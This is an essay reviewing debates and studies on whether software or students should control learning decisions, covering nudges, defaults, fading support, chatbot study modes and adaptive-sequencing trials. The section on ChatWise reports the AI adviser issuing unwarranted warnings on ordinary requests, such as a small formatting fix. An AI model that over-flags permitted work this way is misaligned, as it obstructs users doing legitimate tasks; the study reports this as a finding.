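Refusal is less effective against adaptive nudges. A student who unticks a pre-ticked box on a course website has overridden that default. If she ignores an adaptive reminder at nine in the morning, the software can try the evening, then a different wording, until she responds. Her refusal gives the software data on what works on her. She will also find it harder to notice a pattern, because her classmates see different messages and cannot easily compare them. Yeung adds that users can rarely detect what a system has left out.

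Yeung's examples come from companies such as Google and Facebook, which earn money from people's attention. Yeung makes an argument about how these techniques work but does not measure their strength, so the article can't establish that adaptive reminders influence students more than fixed ones do. A university usually has less data and a better motive than these companies, but its students can't easily leave. According to a 2022 Future of Privacy Forum research brief on Jones's work, most students do not know that universities use such methods, and they cannot withdraw from the campus systems that collect their data.

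The Google Maps example also partly supports steering. The driver chose the destination herself, so each new suggestion serves her own goal, and few drivers feel that rerouting makes them less free. The same persistence would be much more troubling if somebody else had chosen the destination.

### Feedback towards someone else's target

Several German education theorists are also mainly concerned with who chooses the goals. Reinisch (2020), in *Big Data und Algorithmen*, connects learning analytics with cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A cybernetic control loop corrects the gap between an actual value and a target value, as a thermostat does. In the 1960s, Felix von Cube and Helmar Frank tried to build a theory of teaching on this model. Their attempt led to some teaching machines but never got much further. Reinisch thinks that cheap data and networked devices are now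 reviving the approach, with outsiders steering learners through barely noticeable changes to the settings.

Karcher (2020) argues in *Die (kybernetische) Bändigung des Zufalls* ("The (Cybernetic) Taming of Chance") that modern systems look freer than the programmed teaching of the 1960s because learners steer themselves. But learners steer by the gap between their actual and target values, and they bear the responsibility if they fail to close it. Karcher objects that this ignores the social circumstances that affect how each learner does. Waldmann and Walgenbach (2020) make a related point about student dashboards in *Digitalisierung der Hochschulbildung*, describing external discipline and voluntary self-government as interlocking.

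Karcher also objects to prediction itself. The promise of education is that a person can turn out differently from what her background suggests, and a system that treats her future as calculable from her past leaves little room for that. This objection seems too strong, because a university often issues a forecast in the hope of proving it wrong. Karcher acknowledges that the argument is speculative, since learning analytics was not yet established in Germany.

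Weydner-Volkmann and Bär share the worry about preset targets but don't conclude that such feedback must undermine autonomy. They think a student can be autonomous under outside demands and, following the philosopher Beate Rössler, add that the student needs reliable information to deal with those demands in her own way. Even a "scary message" forecasting poor results can therefore support her autonomy, provided that it helps her see where she is heading, shows her other options, and leaves her to weigh them by her own preferences.

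They contrast two ways of designing feedback, and call the first "cybernetic":

| Feedback that measures | Feedback that supports autonomy |
|---|---|
| Reports only what the platform has recorded | Asks questions that help the student assess her own situation |
| Compares students in very different circumstances | Allows for part-time study or caring duties |
| Takes goals and timeframes from the institution | Lets her set her own and adapts to them |
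| Suggests the "optimal" route | Sketches several routes with different emphases |
| Can look more objective than it is | Explains its reasoning and points out its limits |
| Aims at better grades and a streamlined choice of courses | Encourages challenges and a varied choice of courses |

A tool's limits can be explained without technical detail. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär praise AcaWriter, a tool that comments on students' writing, for warning users that they "may have written beautifully crafted nonsense."

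They think it prudent to make interventions opt-in because every intervention adds a constraint. An opt-out design can also be defensible if it aims to keep the student learning and the university makes clear that she could continue learning elsewhere. A message to a student who may drop out would therefore have to present leaving as a real option. They concede that universities have an obvious incentive not to do this.

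Weydner-Volkmann and Bär offer philosophical guidance and do not test their designs on students. They cite a review of 54 papers that found little evidence that learning analytics had improved self-regulated learning, mainly because the systems measured students without giving them helpful feedback. This finding supports their criticism of existing tools more than their alternative.

Weydner-Volkmann and Bär's alternative also involves some steering. Many students like progress bars, but the two want designers to be sceptical of that preference and counter it, because a full bar suggests that learning is over. They would also play down grades. A student who wants high grades and a progress bar could fairly complain that Weydner-Volkmann and Bär have replaced the university's target with one of their own.

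### A right to make mistakes

Yeung describes a liberal principle that people's choices about matters that mainly concern themselves deserve respect because the choices are their own, however foolish. This would give students a right to pick the wrong course or revise badly. Teachers often add that mistakes are useful. Feigenbaum (2021), in *Telling Students it's O.K. to Fail, but Showing Them it Isn't*, suggests that a failed attempt can teach a student more than immediate success would. As the title indicates, Feigenbaum thinks universities undercut this message by how they treat failure.

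All 12 university administrators interviewed in southern Ontario for McMaster University's *Failing to succeed* believed that failure is central to learning. Yet a student can lose her funding after one bad term, and students who fail a course are more than four times as likely to withdraw from it or leave university. Failure may not cause all of these departures, since illness or money trouble could lead a student both to fail and to leave.

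A right to make mistakes is easy to defend for a practice quiz, where a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes, and harder to defend for the last attempt at a compulsory exam. But high stakes alone do not show that someone else should decide. Adults are allowed to leave good jobs and enter bad marriages, and those decisions can be harder to undo than a failed course. High stakes do give the university a reason to make sure the student knows what she is risking.

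Students also make many serious mistakes without deliberately taking a risk. Denley built Degree Compass because students at Austin Peay, especially those first in their families to attend university, took courses they did not need. Denley saw this as an "information problem", since students whose parents had been to university found out more easily how to plan a degree. Someone who doesn't know that a course won't count towards her degree has not chosen to take that risk. Leaving students alone in the name of autonomy mostly benefits those who can get good advice at home.

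Universities also partly control how severe the consequences of failure are. They can allow a second attempt, or protect a scholarship through one bad term. A university that keeps the consequences severe and then cites them as its reason for steering students has partly created the problem it wants to solve. Milder consequences would let more students take risks without anyone choosing for them.

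### Defaults and friends' advice

Suppose one student takes statistics before programming because the website has preselected that order, and her roommate does the same because a friend recommended it. Neither has thought about it for long. The first student is not obviously less free than her roommate, because other people always affect what we can choose. Yeung repeats the example of someone taking the last seat at a bar, which forces the next customer to stand but, on the liberal view, wrongs nobody.

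The roommate knows she has received advice, so she can ask her friend for reasons and discount them if the friend hates programming. A default, however, can influence a student without her noticing that there was a decision to make. Yeung describes the model case of an autonomous decision as one that the person can justify by reasons she has endorsed. A student who never noticed the default can't give such reasons.

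This problem comes from hiding defaults, and a university can correct it. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier food is more prominent because many customers want to eat well but find it difficult. The sign might make the nudge acceptable, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but Yeung expects it to interfere with the nudge's effect. A course website could similarly explain why statistics comes first and include a button next to the explanation for changing the order.

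A student who reads the explanation and keeps the order seems about as free as her roommate. She may even be better placed if the website's reason rests on evidence and the friend was guessing. Friends can also apply pressure, and turning down their advice may be more awkward than unticking a box. But if most students change the order after reading the explanation, the default worked only because they did not notice it, and it did make them less free. A university could test this by showing the explanation to half of its students.

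### Goals that come from other people

A student may want to become a doctor because her parents are doctors, or want high grades because everyone around her does. If such goals do not count as her own, hardly anyone has goals of their own, and there is little left for learner authority to protect. Karcher does not go that far. He rejects the ideas that a student is fully calculable or fully sovereign, and quotes the philosopher Käte Meyer-Drawe's view that people are always determined and free at once. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär would agree with most of this, but they are more hopeful than Karcher that feedback can leave room for that freedom.

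The education researcher Gabi Reinmann distinguishes three ways in which a learner can direct herself. She can manage her own attention and motivation. She can use whatever leeway an institution gives her, such as a choice between two exams. She can also reconcile her own goals and values with what others demand of her, and in doing so can make a goal that came from other people her own. A reminder to start an essay helps only with managing attention and motivation.

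Rössler's account suggests how to tell whether a learner's goal is her own. People stop holding a poorly founded belief once they realise how doubtful it is, and the same is plausibly true of goals. If the medical student understands how much her parents influenced her, sees what else she could study and still wants to be a doctor, the goal is her own. If she gives it up as soon as she thinks about it, it probably never was, though her clicks and grades could look the same in both cases.

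The test is harder to apply when the software helped form the goal. MyFuture suggests majors to students who have not yet picked one, based on where they will probably do well. A student who takes up accounting at its suggestion may come to love the subject, but she might have come to love chemistry just as much. Her later approval can't show that the system was right to steer her towards accounting rather than chemistry. It matters more whether she saw both options, and the reasons for the suggestion, before she chose.

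## The case for guided choice that passes control to the learner

The third position on who should decide is that the system should give beginners a few options and help them choose, then hand over more decisions as they become able to make them. The reason is that students get better at choosing. A first-year student may have no basis for choosing between accounting and chemistry, but she has one after a term of each, so it may be right for software to decide for her in September and wrong for it to keep doing so in May.

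Teachers already work this way with skills. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helps small children build a wooden pyramid, a kind of support they called "scaffolding". Fading means withdrawing that support step by step. A maths tutor might show a complete solution, then one with the last line missing, then only the problem. Fading can apply to decisions too. The software first picks the exercise, later suggests two, and finally waits for the student to pick one.

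Supporters of this position agree that beginners often choose badly and that nobody learns to choose without practice. They therefore ask any designer who takes a decision away from a student to plan how to give it back.

### Finding out who decides

To make such a plan, a designer has to know who makes the decision now. Borchers and colleagues offer a method for working this out, the Agency Allocation Framework, which is neutral on whether to automate more or less. A researcher takes one decision and describes it in five steps, preferably before collecting any data. Their example is what a student does when she gets stuck in a tutoring program.

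1. Specify the decision and the options. The student can ask for a hint, try again, wait or give up. She could also ask a teacher, open a textbook or take a break, but the program doesn't offer these options and may not record them.
2. Identify who has authority over it. The student can act, but the program determines when hints are available, how many attempts she gets and whether help arrives unasked. Her teacher or school may limit hints as well.
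3. Describe the choice architecture. A prominent hint button, or a hint that appears after repeated errors, shifts control towards the program. More of the decision stays with the student if she has to ask. The researcher also notes whether she can refuse or delay help.
4. State the evidence, what it leaves out, and who is accountable. The program's logs contain hint requests and pauses, but not whether she found the help intrusive or felt able to refuse it. Frequent hint use could mean that she is gaming the system, that the hints work well, or that the program has been too directive. The researcher has to say who would be responsible in each case.
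5. Set the time horizon. Over one exercise, automatic hints can look like a success because students make fewer errors and finish more problems. Over a year, the same students may get little practice at judging when they need help.

The time horizon matters most for the third position. Borchers and colleagues want to distinguish systems that support students temporarily and then return control from systems that take control permanently. The two can look the same over a short period, so researchers have to follow students for longer, ideally until the support has ended.

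The framework has had little testing. Borchers and colleagues apply it to an illustrative tutoring system and say that others still need to validate it. They also leave aside how power and inequality affect whose agency a system supports. A researcher could use the five steps to show that a university controls a decision, but would need a separate argument about whether it should.

### Bounded agency

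Borchers and colleagues recommend a design direction they call "bounded agency". The system keeps its overall structure but lets the student choose at certain points. It offers only options that she can understand and that make a real difference. It tells her what she would give up with each one, lets her change her mind where possible, and helps her choose better over time. They would judge such a system by whether students make informed decisions that fit their goals, given their time and workload, rather than by how many options it offers.

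Suppose a student has forty exercises left in a statistics course. A locked sequence would assign her the next one, while full control would let her pick from all forty. A bounded design might offer her two options: ten more problems on probability, where she got half the answers wrong last week, or a start on regression, which she needs for the next assignment. Each takes about twenty minutes, and she can switch at any point. If the options were two nearly identical sets of probability problems, choosing between them would give her little control over what she studies.

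Guided choice is appealing largely because the learner can switch. A poor choice sets her back twenty minutes, so there is little reason to prevent it, and she may learn from it. If she starts regression, gets lost and goes back, she has learned something about her readiness from experience rather than from the software. A major is much harder to change, so a university has more reason to keep guiding that choice, or to let students try a subject with little at stake before they commit.

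Whoever picks the short list still has a lot of influence. Borchers and colleagues warn that systems built to maximise predicted success may steer some learners towards "safer" routes, away from advanced material they would have valued. A list of only two options makes such steering easier and less noticeable. A course could reduce the risk by always including one harder option and a link to everything else.

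### Boosts and self-nudges

A student can gain control over a decision without getting any better at making it. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff address this problem with the idea of a boost, which builds a person's competence to make her own choices instead of steering her towards one of them. The effect of a nudge usually disappears when the intervention stops, but the effect of a boost should last as long as the person keeps the skill. A standard example of a boost is teaching people to turn probabilities into numbers of patients, so that they can work out what a positive medical test means.

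By this test, a message telling a student to revise is a nudge, and a lesson on planning a week of revision is a boost. HelpCoach, the add-on for chatbot users, is a boost if students still ask better questions after they stop using it.

Boosts are usually less paternalistic than nudges because the student has to learn the skill and then decide to use it. But a university that makes an unwilling student take a study-skills course purely for her own good is acting paternalistically, even though the course is a boost. Boosts also only fix some problems. A lesson on planning might help a student who finds spaced study hard to organise, but it won't give more time to a student who has none to spare.

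In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (2022), Samuli Reijula and Hertwig argue that people can learn how nudges work and then use them on themselves, for example by setting reminders, putting temptations out of reach or making a commitment to a friend. A student self-nudges when she leaves her phone in another room or asks her course website to message her every Tuesday at six.

Self-nudging largely avoids Hausman and Welch's complaint that nudges impose one agent's will on another, because the same person designs the nudge and responds to it. It also gives software that gradually withdraws its support a specific task to hand over. The software can start by sending reminders, then teach the student to write her own.

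### Chatbots that hold back answers

Students can already nudge themselves in this way with general chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a student can turn on study mode by typing "@study" and selecting it, and turn it off by deleting an icon. In this mode, ChatGPT asks questions, explains ideas step by step and checks her understanding, though it may still give direct answers. When OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, it consisted of written instructions to the ordinary model, which caused some inconsistent behaviour.

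Other companies have similar modes. Anthropic opened one to all users of its chatbot Claude in 2025, and users could turn it off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. In November 2026, Google announced that its version, Guided Learning, was coming to Search and Google Classroom (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*).

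Because the student can easily opt out, she keeps nearly all the authority. She can decide at six in the evening to work through a problem, then drop the plan at midnight. That is probably enough for someone who wants help understanding a topic, but it does little for someone who struggles to keep to her plans.

Parents and institutions can make it harder for learners to opt out. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that refuses to do your kid’s homework* (Keverenge, 2026) describes its homework reminder, which can redirect students from asking for an answer to working through the problem.

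ChatGPT also has "Study hours", when new chats start in study mode. Either the teenager or a linked parent can set them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. They are a self-nudge if the teenager sets them, but come closer to paternalism if a parent sets them against her wishes, although she can still avoid study mode by continuing an old conversation. Some institutions that use ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, can require study mode in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI then removes the option to select it.

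Google says it will keep Google Search and its Gemini tools off for school pupils' accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). The school decides whether to opt in, so a pupil who wants the tools has to wait for its approval.

None of these controls amounts to fading. A student can ask study mode for harder questions, but OpenAI describes no schedule for reducing the guidance as she improves. When ChatGPT identifies her as 18 or older, her account may leave the teen version, which can end her parents' controls. This is the closest thing to a handover, but it depends on her age, not on whether she has learned to manage her own study.

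### When one AI supervises the use of another

An alternative is to leave the chatbot unchanged and add a second AI that comments on how the student uses it. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) examine this approach in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*. Members of their team built ChatWise, a browser extension that reads a student's requests to ChatGPT and responds with advice. When one student asked ChatGPT for "some possible options", ChatWise asked the student to clarify the task, describe what they had already considered and say what they hoped to achieve.

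Eighteen graduate students at a European technical university, aged 23 to 46, tried ChatWise in a workshop. Their backgrounds were related to AI, computer system design or learning analytics. Each chose to review a research paper or solve two easy programming problems, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise added. Afterwards they discussed what had helped or annoyed them and designed improvements. Fan and colleagues analysed 185 requests and the advice that followed, 174 written comments, 17 storyboards and 5 group designs.

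Some students welcomed the advice. One wrote that it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought ChatWise misjudged what they should do themselves. One programmer had already solved the problem and wanted help with a small formatting error, but still got a red warning about direct assistance. Another followed the advice to break the problem into smaller steps, but ChatWise also treated the smaller requests as too direct.

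Students' next requests tended to fit the advice when they were clarifying a task or explaining their own thinking, and to bypass it when they wanted complete code, a full draft or a change of wording. Skipping reflection does no harm when a student is fixing a comma, but a student who asks for complete code might hand over the thinking she needs to practise. The logs aren't enough to establish that ChatWise caused any of the changes, since ChatGPT's replies or the students' own ideas could also have led to them.

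Fan and colleagues describe four tensions in what the students wanted:

- They valued quick help from ChatGPT, but also prompts to reflect.
- They wanted advice early, but also room to work things out over several turns. Three said they lost interest in the advice once ChatGPT had given a ready-made solution, and 10 of the 17 storyboards put the advice before the student sends a request.
- They wanted to notice the advice without having it cover the screen or break their concentration.
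- They wanted it to adapt to their level, but also wanted to control how it did so.

An AI meant to protect a student's control over her thinking also takes over some of that control, because it has to judge when she should reflect and which requests are acceptable. Fan and colleagues ask "who regulates the regulator?" They separate authority over how a task proceeds, over which thinking the student does herself, and over how the AI takes part. A compulsory pause before every request might protect her thinking, but it would reduce her say over the task and the AI.

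They propose letting students regulate the second AI. A student could dispute its advice, postpone or revisit it, choose how much of it to see, and correct the system's assumptions about her. These proposals are sensible, but they are still only designs, and nobody in the workshop used a working version. The participants were also unusually well prepared to argue with an AI tutor. A 15-year-old might accept a mistaken warning without question, or close the window for good.

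### A student who has not revised for five days

In an invented case, a student has a statistics exam in three weeks, and the course website has recorded no revision for five days. The university could have set up its reminders in three ways, each sharing the decision with her differently. With a default reminder, the website messages every student after five days without revision unless she has turned the messages off. With an offered reminder, it asks her at the start of term whether she wants such messages. The third version follows a rule she wrote herself in September: "If I go five days without revising, message me at six with my plan."

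In all three versions, she has to decide whether to revise tonight. The message may give her two options, to dismiss it or start a practice set, but she could also revise from paper, finish her chemistry report or go to bed because she has flu.

The versions differ in who holds authority and in the choice architecture:

| | Default reminder | Offered reminder | Her own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that messages will come? | The university | The student, by accepting | The student, by writing the rule |
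| Who decides the timing and content? | The university | The university | The student |
| What happens if she does nothing in September? | She gets messages | She gets none | She gets none |
| How does she stop them? | She finds the setting | She withdraws her agreement | She edits or deletes the rule |

The website has the same poor evidence in each case. Five days without a login could mean that the student has forgotten about the exam or that she has spent them in the library with a textbook. She is best placed to correct this, and her own rule lets her do so in advance, for instance by suspending messages in the week of her chemistry deadline. The university is accountable for a needless default message, but she is mostly responsible for one that her own rule produces, provided the website carried out the rule correctly.

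The best version depends on the time horizon. The default has an advantage for getting as many students as possible to revise this week, because students who put off revising may also put off accepting an offer or writing a rule. Over a year, writing rules might help a student more, because she has to think about when she slips and what gets her started again. But she might also write one rule in September and never think about it again.

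None of the three is paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because a reminder doesn't limit what she can do. A rule that also blocks her games for an hour does. If she wants to play on the fifth evening, the software stops her because she told it to earlier. Whether that is paternalistic depends, as with the locked exercises, on whether her earlier agreement or her present wish counts. Letting her cancel the block after a ten-minute wait would leave her the final say without making the rule useless.

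A university could change the version a student gets during the course. It could start each student on the default. After the third reminder, the website could ask whether she wants to keep the reminders, stop them or write her own rule, and show her two examples. If for a month after that she starts revising before each reminder is due, the website could suggest waiting ten days instead of five. If she later stops revising for two weeks, it could offer the old reminders again, which she could accept or refuse.

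### Choosing is a burden

Beginners may not want all these decisions. Borchers and colleagues cite an experiment with a Python course in which more choice and information went with higher motivation but not with better learning. The researchers who ran it blamed the extra burden of deciding. A student struggling with statistics may reasonably resent having to design her own reminders as well.

Bounded agency seems to deal with the burden of choice, because it asks for only a few decisions at a time and the default can stay on for students who ignore every offer. It does not seem to deal with the inequality that may follow. Students who already plan well will take control quickly, while the others may stay on the default until they graduate. A university could give those students more practice and teaching, but it would then have to spend the most effort on the students least likely to respond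 to an offer.

### The handover may never come

Control can stay with an AI tutor permanently without anyone planning it. A company that charges per active user loses money when students stop needing its tutor. A university's completion rate may fall if it withdraws support, and students may like having someone else keep track for them. Good results with the support on can also make everyone reluctant to switch it off, even though those results don't measure how students would manage alone.

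Without an outside check, a promise to phase out support is easy to postpone. The best protection is to set a date or condition in advance for handing control to students, and to test them without support along the way. A course might switch off reminders for a randomly chosen half of the class for two weeks, long before the exam, and see who keeps revising. Schools could write such tests into their contracts with vendors.

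But some support never needs to fade. Adults use calendars all their lives, and a student who still relies on her own reminder rule at forty has lost little, as long as she can change it. It would be more worrying if she still needed software to tell her whether she had understood a chapter. Designers should therefore put more effort into gradually withdrawing help with judgement than into withdrawing help with memory.

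### Someone still decides when a learner is ready

If a system waits until a student is ready before giving her control, whoever defines "ready" still makes an important decision for her. A student who disagrees may have to appeal to the same software that rated her too low. Passing control to the learner then looks like ordinary paternalism that ends when someone else decides it should.

For decisions that are easy to reverse, the designer can drop the test, which avoids the problem. The student takes control when she asks for it and can give it back. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a test may be justified, but it should work more like a driving test than a hidden score. Learner drivers know what the examiner requires, can apply when they feel prepared, and keep their licence after one bad week. A student should be able to see the threshold, try to meet it early, and ask a teacher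 to overrule the result.

This reply works less well for study methods. A student who tries regression too soon will notice that she is lost, but one who switches from mixed to blocked practice may notice only that her homework has become easier, because the harm to her learning appears weeks later. She can reverse the choice but sees no reason to. Before handing over that decision, the system would have to let her try both methods and then show her how she did on a later test.

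## Whether students learn more, and stay independent, when the system decides

The disagreement between the three positions is partly about facts. If software picks exercises and hints better than students do, that supports steering. If students can't manage once the software is gone, that is a reason to let them choose, or to hand control over gradually. An exam taken without the software shows what students have learned, but not whether they could plan their own study afterwards. None of the experiments below tested that directly.

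### How software picks the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the longer trials of adaptive sequencing, a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The analysis covered 770 students. All the students watched the same lectures and had the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers away. A random half worked through a fixed sequence of practice problems that went from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose whether each new problem would be easy, medium, hard or very hard.

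To pick well, the algorithm needs an estimate of how much a student has mastered, since mastery can't be observed directly. Many older systems treat each skill as either learned or not learned, and revise their estimate after each right or wrong answer. That would have worked badly in this course. Students could resubmit their code as often as they liked and had to solve each problem before moving on to the next, so they all succeeded eventually. They rarely succeeded on the first attempt, often because of small syntax errors.

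Chung and colleagues therefore count attempts. Their model describes a student's progress in a module with three hidden numbers:

- her floor, which is the number of attempts she would still need on a standard problem after as much practice as possible;
- the extra attempts she needs at the start, on top of that floor;
- her learning speed, which determines how quickly the extra attempts disappear.

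A language model reads the successive versions of a student's code and counts only serious attempts, ignoring corrected typos and changes to spacing. The number of serious attempts explained 14 percent of the variation in students' results, compared with 8 percent for the number of all submissions. A language model also rates the student's conversations with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking about a concept than for asking for the answer. The software uses this rating to help predict, at the start of a module, whether she will be a fast or a slow learner. Chung and colleagues tested these initial predictions and found that 73 out of 102 were right. During the module, the software updates its prediction using only her serious attempts.

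It does this with a particle filter. Each particle is a candidate set of the three hidden numbers, taken from earlier students' data and given a probability. After every problem, the software raises the probability of the candidates that best predicted what the student did.

This example of an update uses invented numbers and only two candidates. In both, the student initially needs four attempts on a standard problem and can never need fewer than one, so she can improve by at most three attempts. She is a fast learner in one candidate, with a speed of 0.5, and a slow learner in the other, with a speed of 0.1. The software initially gives each candidate a probability of 50 percent.

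1. The student gets an easy problem. In the model, working on an easy problem multiplies the extra attempts by e^(−1.2 × speed). A fast learner's three extra attempts shrink to 1.65 and a slow learner's to 2.66. Adding the floor of one gives 2.65 and 3.66.
2. The model multiplies these figures by 0.9 to predict the attempts on this easy problem, which gives 2.38 for a fast learner and 3.29 for a slow one. Harder problems have higher multipliers.
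3. The student needs one serious attempt. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, a fast learner would need exactly one about 22.0 percent of the time, and a slow learner 12.2 percent.
4. Since the candidates started out equally likely, the new probability that she is a fast learner is 22.0 / (22.0 + 12.2), or 64 percent. If she had needed six attempts, it would have fallen to 26 percent.

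The software then chooses the next difficulty. The designers set by hand how far the extra attempts must shrink before a student is ready for each level. A fast learner would now have 55 percent of them left and should get a medium problem, while a slow learner would have 89 percent left and should get another easy one. A choice scores 1 if it matches the right level and loses 0.25 for each level it is off. With a 0.64 chance that the student is a fast learner, a medium problem has an expected score of 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.91, and an easy one 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.84, so the software picks medium. The real algorithm looks ten problems ahead, although looking only one ahead did almost as well in simulations.

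The algorithm therefore targets the difficulty that its designers consider right for a student at that stage. The score does not depend on what she would like to practise.

### What the adaptive sequence achieved

The course ended with a two-hour exam on paper, with no digital devices. Students in the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher than those in the fixed group, which would put the average adaptive student ahead of about 56 percent of the fixed group. The difference was about 3.6 marks out of 100, and the fixed group averaged about 32.

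Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This fits the argument that novices are the least able to choose well for themselves. However, the difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that beginners gained is stronger than the evidence that experienced students didn't. The gain was also larger in less selective schools (0.17 SD) than in more selective ones (0.04 SD), but chance could easily explain that difference.

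The overall result is somewhat fragile too. Chung and colleagues left out 154 final-year students because the adaptive software only started working about halfway through their shortened course. The reason is sensible, but this exclusion was not among those they had registered in advance. With these students included, the estimate falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer statistically significant. Earlier evidence is mixed. Of the 31 comparisons of adaptive systems that Chung and colleagues list, 12 found no significant difference.

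The adaptive group completed about as many problems as the fixed group but spent longer on each. The Hechinger Report reported that they spent about three more minutes per problem and about an hour on each module, twice as long as the fixed group. Over ten modules, that adds up to five extra hours or more. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains almost all of the gain, but they warn that they did not assign engagement at random, so something else could have raised both effort and scores. Their students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen a university application and may have been glad to spend the time, but a student with a job might prefer to save the five hours and score 3.6 marks lower.

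The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which could have raised scores without any personalisation. Chung and colleagues examined this using data from an earlier pilot in which some students received problems of random difficulty. They found no clear benefit from harder problems overall; only students with a coding background benefited. But that analysis covers just 28 students, so it can't rule out that harder problems contributed to the adaptive group's scores.

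Both groups had their problems chosen for them, one by a fixed sequence and the other adaptively, so the trial can't show whether students would have done better or worse by choosing for themselves. A beginner who could pick freely might have skipped the easy problems in the fixed sequence, or done only easy ones. No one checked whether the adaptive group became better or worse at organising their own practice. The gain held on an exam taken without the chatbot, which is good evidence of learning, but students didn't choose the exam questions either.

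### Letting learners pick their own exercises

Xie, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments*, did vary how much learners could choose. Theirs is the Python experiment that Borchers and colleagues cite on the burden of choice. Seventy-nine adults, mostly students and nearly all new to programming, used a website called Codeitz for a week and then took a test. Xie and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

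- **Choice with advice** (25 people). Learners saw a map of the concepts and could open any lesson or exercise. The site recommended exercises and showed bars with its estimate of how well they had mastered each concept.
- **Choice without advice** (23 people). Learners had the map and the same freedom, but no recommendations or bars.
- **Little choice** (31 people). The site picked the next exercise. Learners could attempt it, read the related lesson or go back to earlier material.

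The median test scores were 23.5, 23.0 and 21.8 out of 39.5, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But a study this small can't show that choice makes no difference. Based on Xie and colleagues' figures, having little choice could have been up to about half a standard deviation better or worse than having choice without advice. The study would not have detected an effect the size of the one in Taipei.

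Learners with little choice did a median of 29 exercises, compared with 43 in each of the other two groups. Xie and colleagues suggest that more choice and information may have motivated people. The little-choice group scored about the same as the others, so the site may also have saved them some practice they did not need.

The comments partly explain the burden. One low scorer who had both choice and advice got lost in the map and wrote that, instead of choosing the next lesson, "it would have been more helpful if it was just given". Some people with little choice complained that they could not see how much of the course was left or how its topics fitted together. A site could fix this by showing everyone the map, without giving them more control over the order of lessons.

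The advice was not very good either. The site based its recommendations on settings that experts had estimated, and at first it had no information about the learner. Two of the top scorers in the group with both choice and advice tried the recommendations but dropped them because they led to exercises that were too advanced. Learners with little choice couldn't drop them. The experiment therefore compares learners' choices with those of one rather poor recommender, and a better one might have outperformed the learners.

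Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, made a similar comparison with more than 1,000 people in an online linear algebra course. For one group, an algorithm chose which of 12 activities each learner did and when to stop. A second group did the activities in a fixed order, and a third chose for themselves. The algorithm's reward rose with learners' improvement between a test before the course and one after it, and fell with every activity it assigned. Learners in the algorithm's group improved more than those in the fixed-order group and did fewer activities. Compared with those who chose for themselves, they improved about as much, did fewer activities and were less likely to drop out.

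The trial by Bassen and colleagues is the most direct comparison so far between letting software decide and letting learners choose, and it suggests that the software's main advantage was saving time. Chung and colleagues list the trial as showing a significant gain over self-direction, but Bassen and colleagues report that gain only over the fixed order. Even equal scores are hard to interpret, because dropout differed between the groups and only people who finished took the final test. If the weakest learners left the self-directed group but stayed in the algorithm's group, the self-directed group's average would be misleadingly high.

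### Compulsory help and help on demand

None of these trials measured the effect on students' autonomy. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that did, each a five-week physics study with one year group at a high school in southwest China. The school did not allow smart devices in class, so students handed in their work on paper and received printed feedback.

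Dai and colleagues analysed 121 students in the first experiment. Students reported the homework problems they had got wrong, and the system sent the same problems back to two of the three groups two days and seven days later. One of these groups also received AI-written hints, which explained the relevant ideas without giving the answer, and a separate booklet with the workbook's answers. The other received only the problems and the answers. The control group reported its mistakes but got nothing back. Dai and colleagues call this compulsory use because teachers required students to submit their mistakes and use the feedback, though 11 of the 80 students in the two feedback groups never used it.

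In the second experiment, held the following term, students decided when to ask for help. One group also chose the kind of help: a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems. Another group could only flag a problem or topic, and an algorithm picked the kind of help based on how often and how recently the student had asked. A control group got no help from the system. Dai and colleagues analysed 266 students. Of the 175 in the two groups with access to the system, fewer than half used it.

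Dai and colleagues split the students in each experiment into thirds by their earlier physics marks. The table shows the difference from the control group in standard deviations (SD), with statistically significant results in bold. "Autonomy" is the score on a questionnaire about self-regulated learning in the first experiment and on a broader one about learner autonomy in the second.

| Arrangement | Exam, top third | Exam, middle third | Exam, bottom third | Autonomy, top third | Autonomy, middle third | Autonomy, bottom third |
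|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, AI hints and answers | 0.11 | 0.10 | **0.67** | **−0.48** | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Compulsory, answers only | −0.04 | **−0.54** | 0.74 | **−0.97** | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| On demand, student picks the kind of help | 0.38 (**significant**) | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.20 | **−0.38** |
| On demand, algorithm picks the kind of help | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.02 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

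Compulsory review with AI hints raised the exam results of the weakest students, but the strongest students gained nothing on the exam and reported regulating their own learning less. When students could ask for whatever help they wanted, the strongest did better on the exam, while the weakest gained nothing and reported less autonomy. The drop in the weakest students' reported autonomy was larger (0.55 SD) on the questions about managing their own study, and there was no sign of a drop on the questions about authority and relationships.

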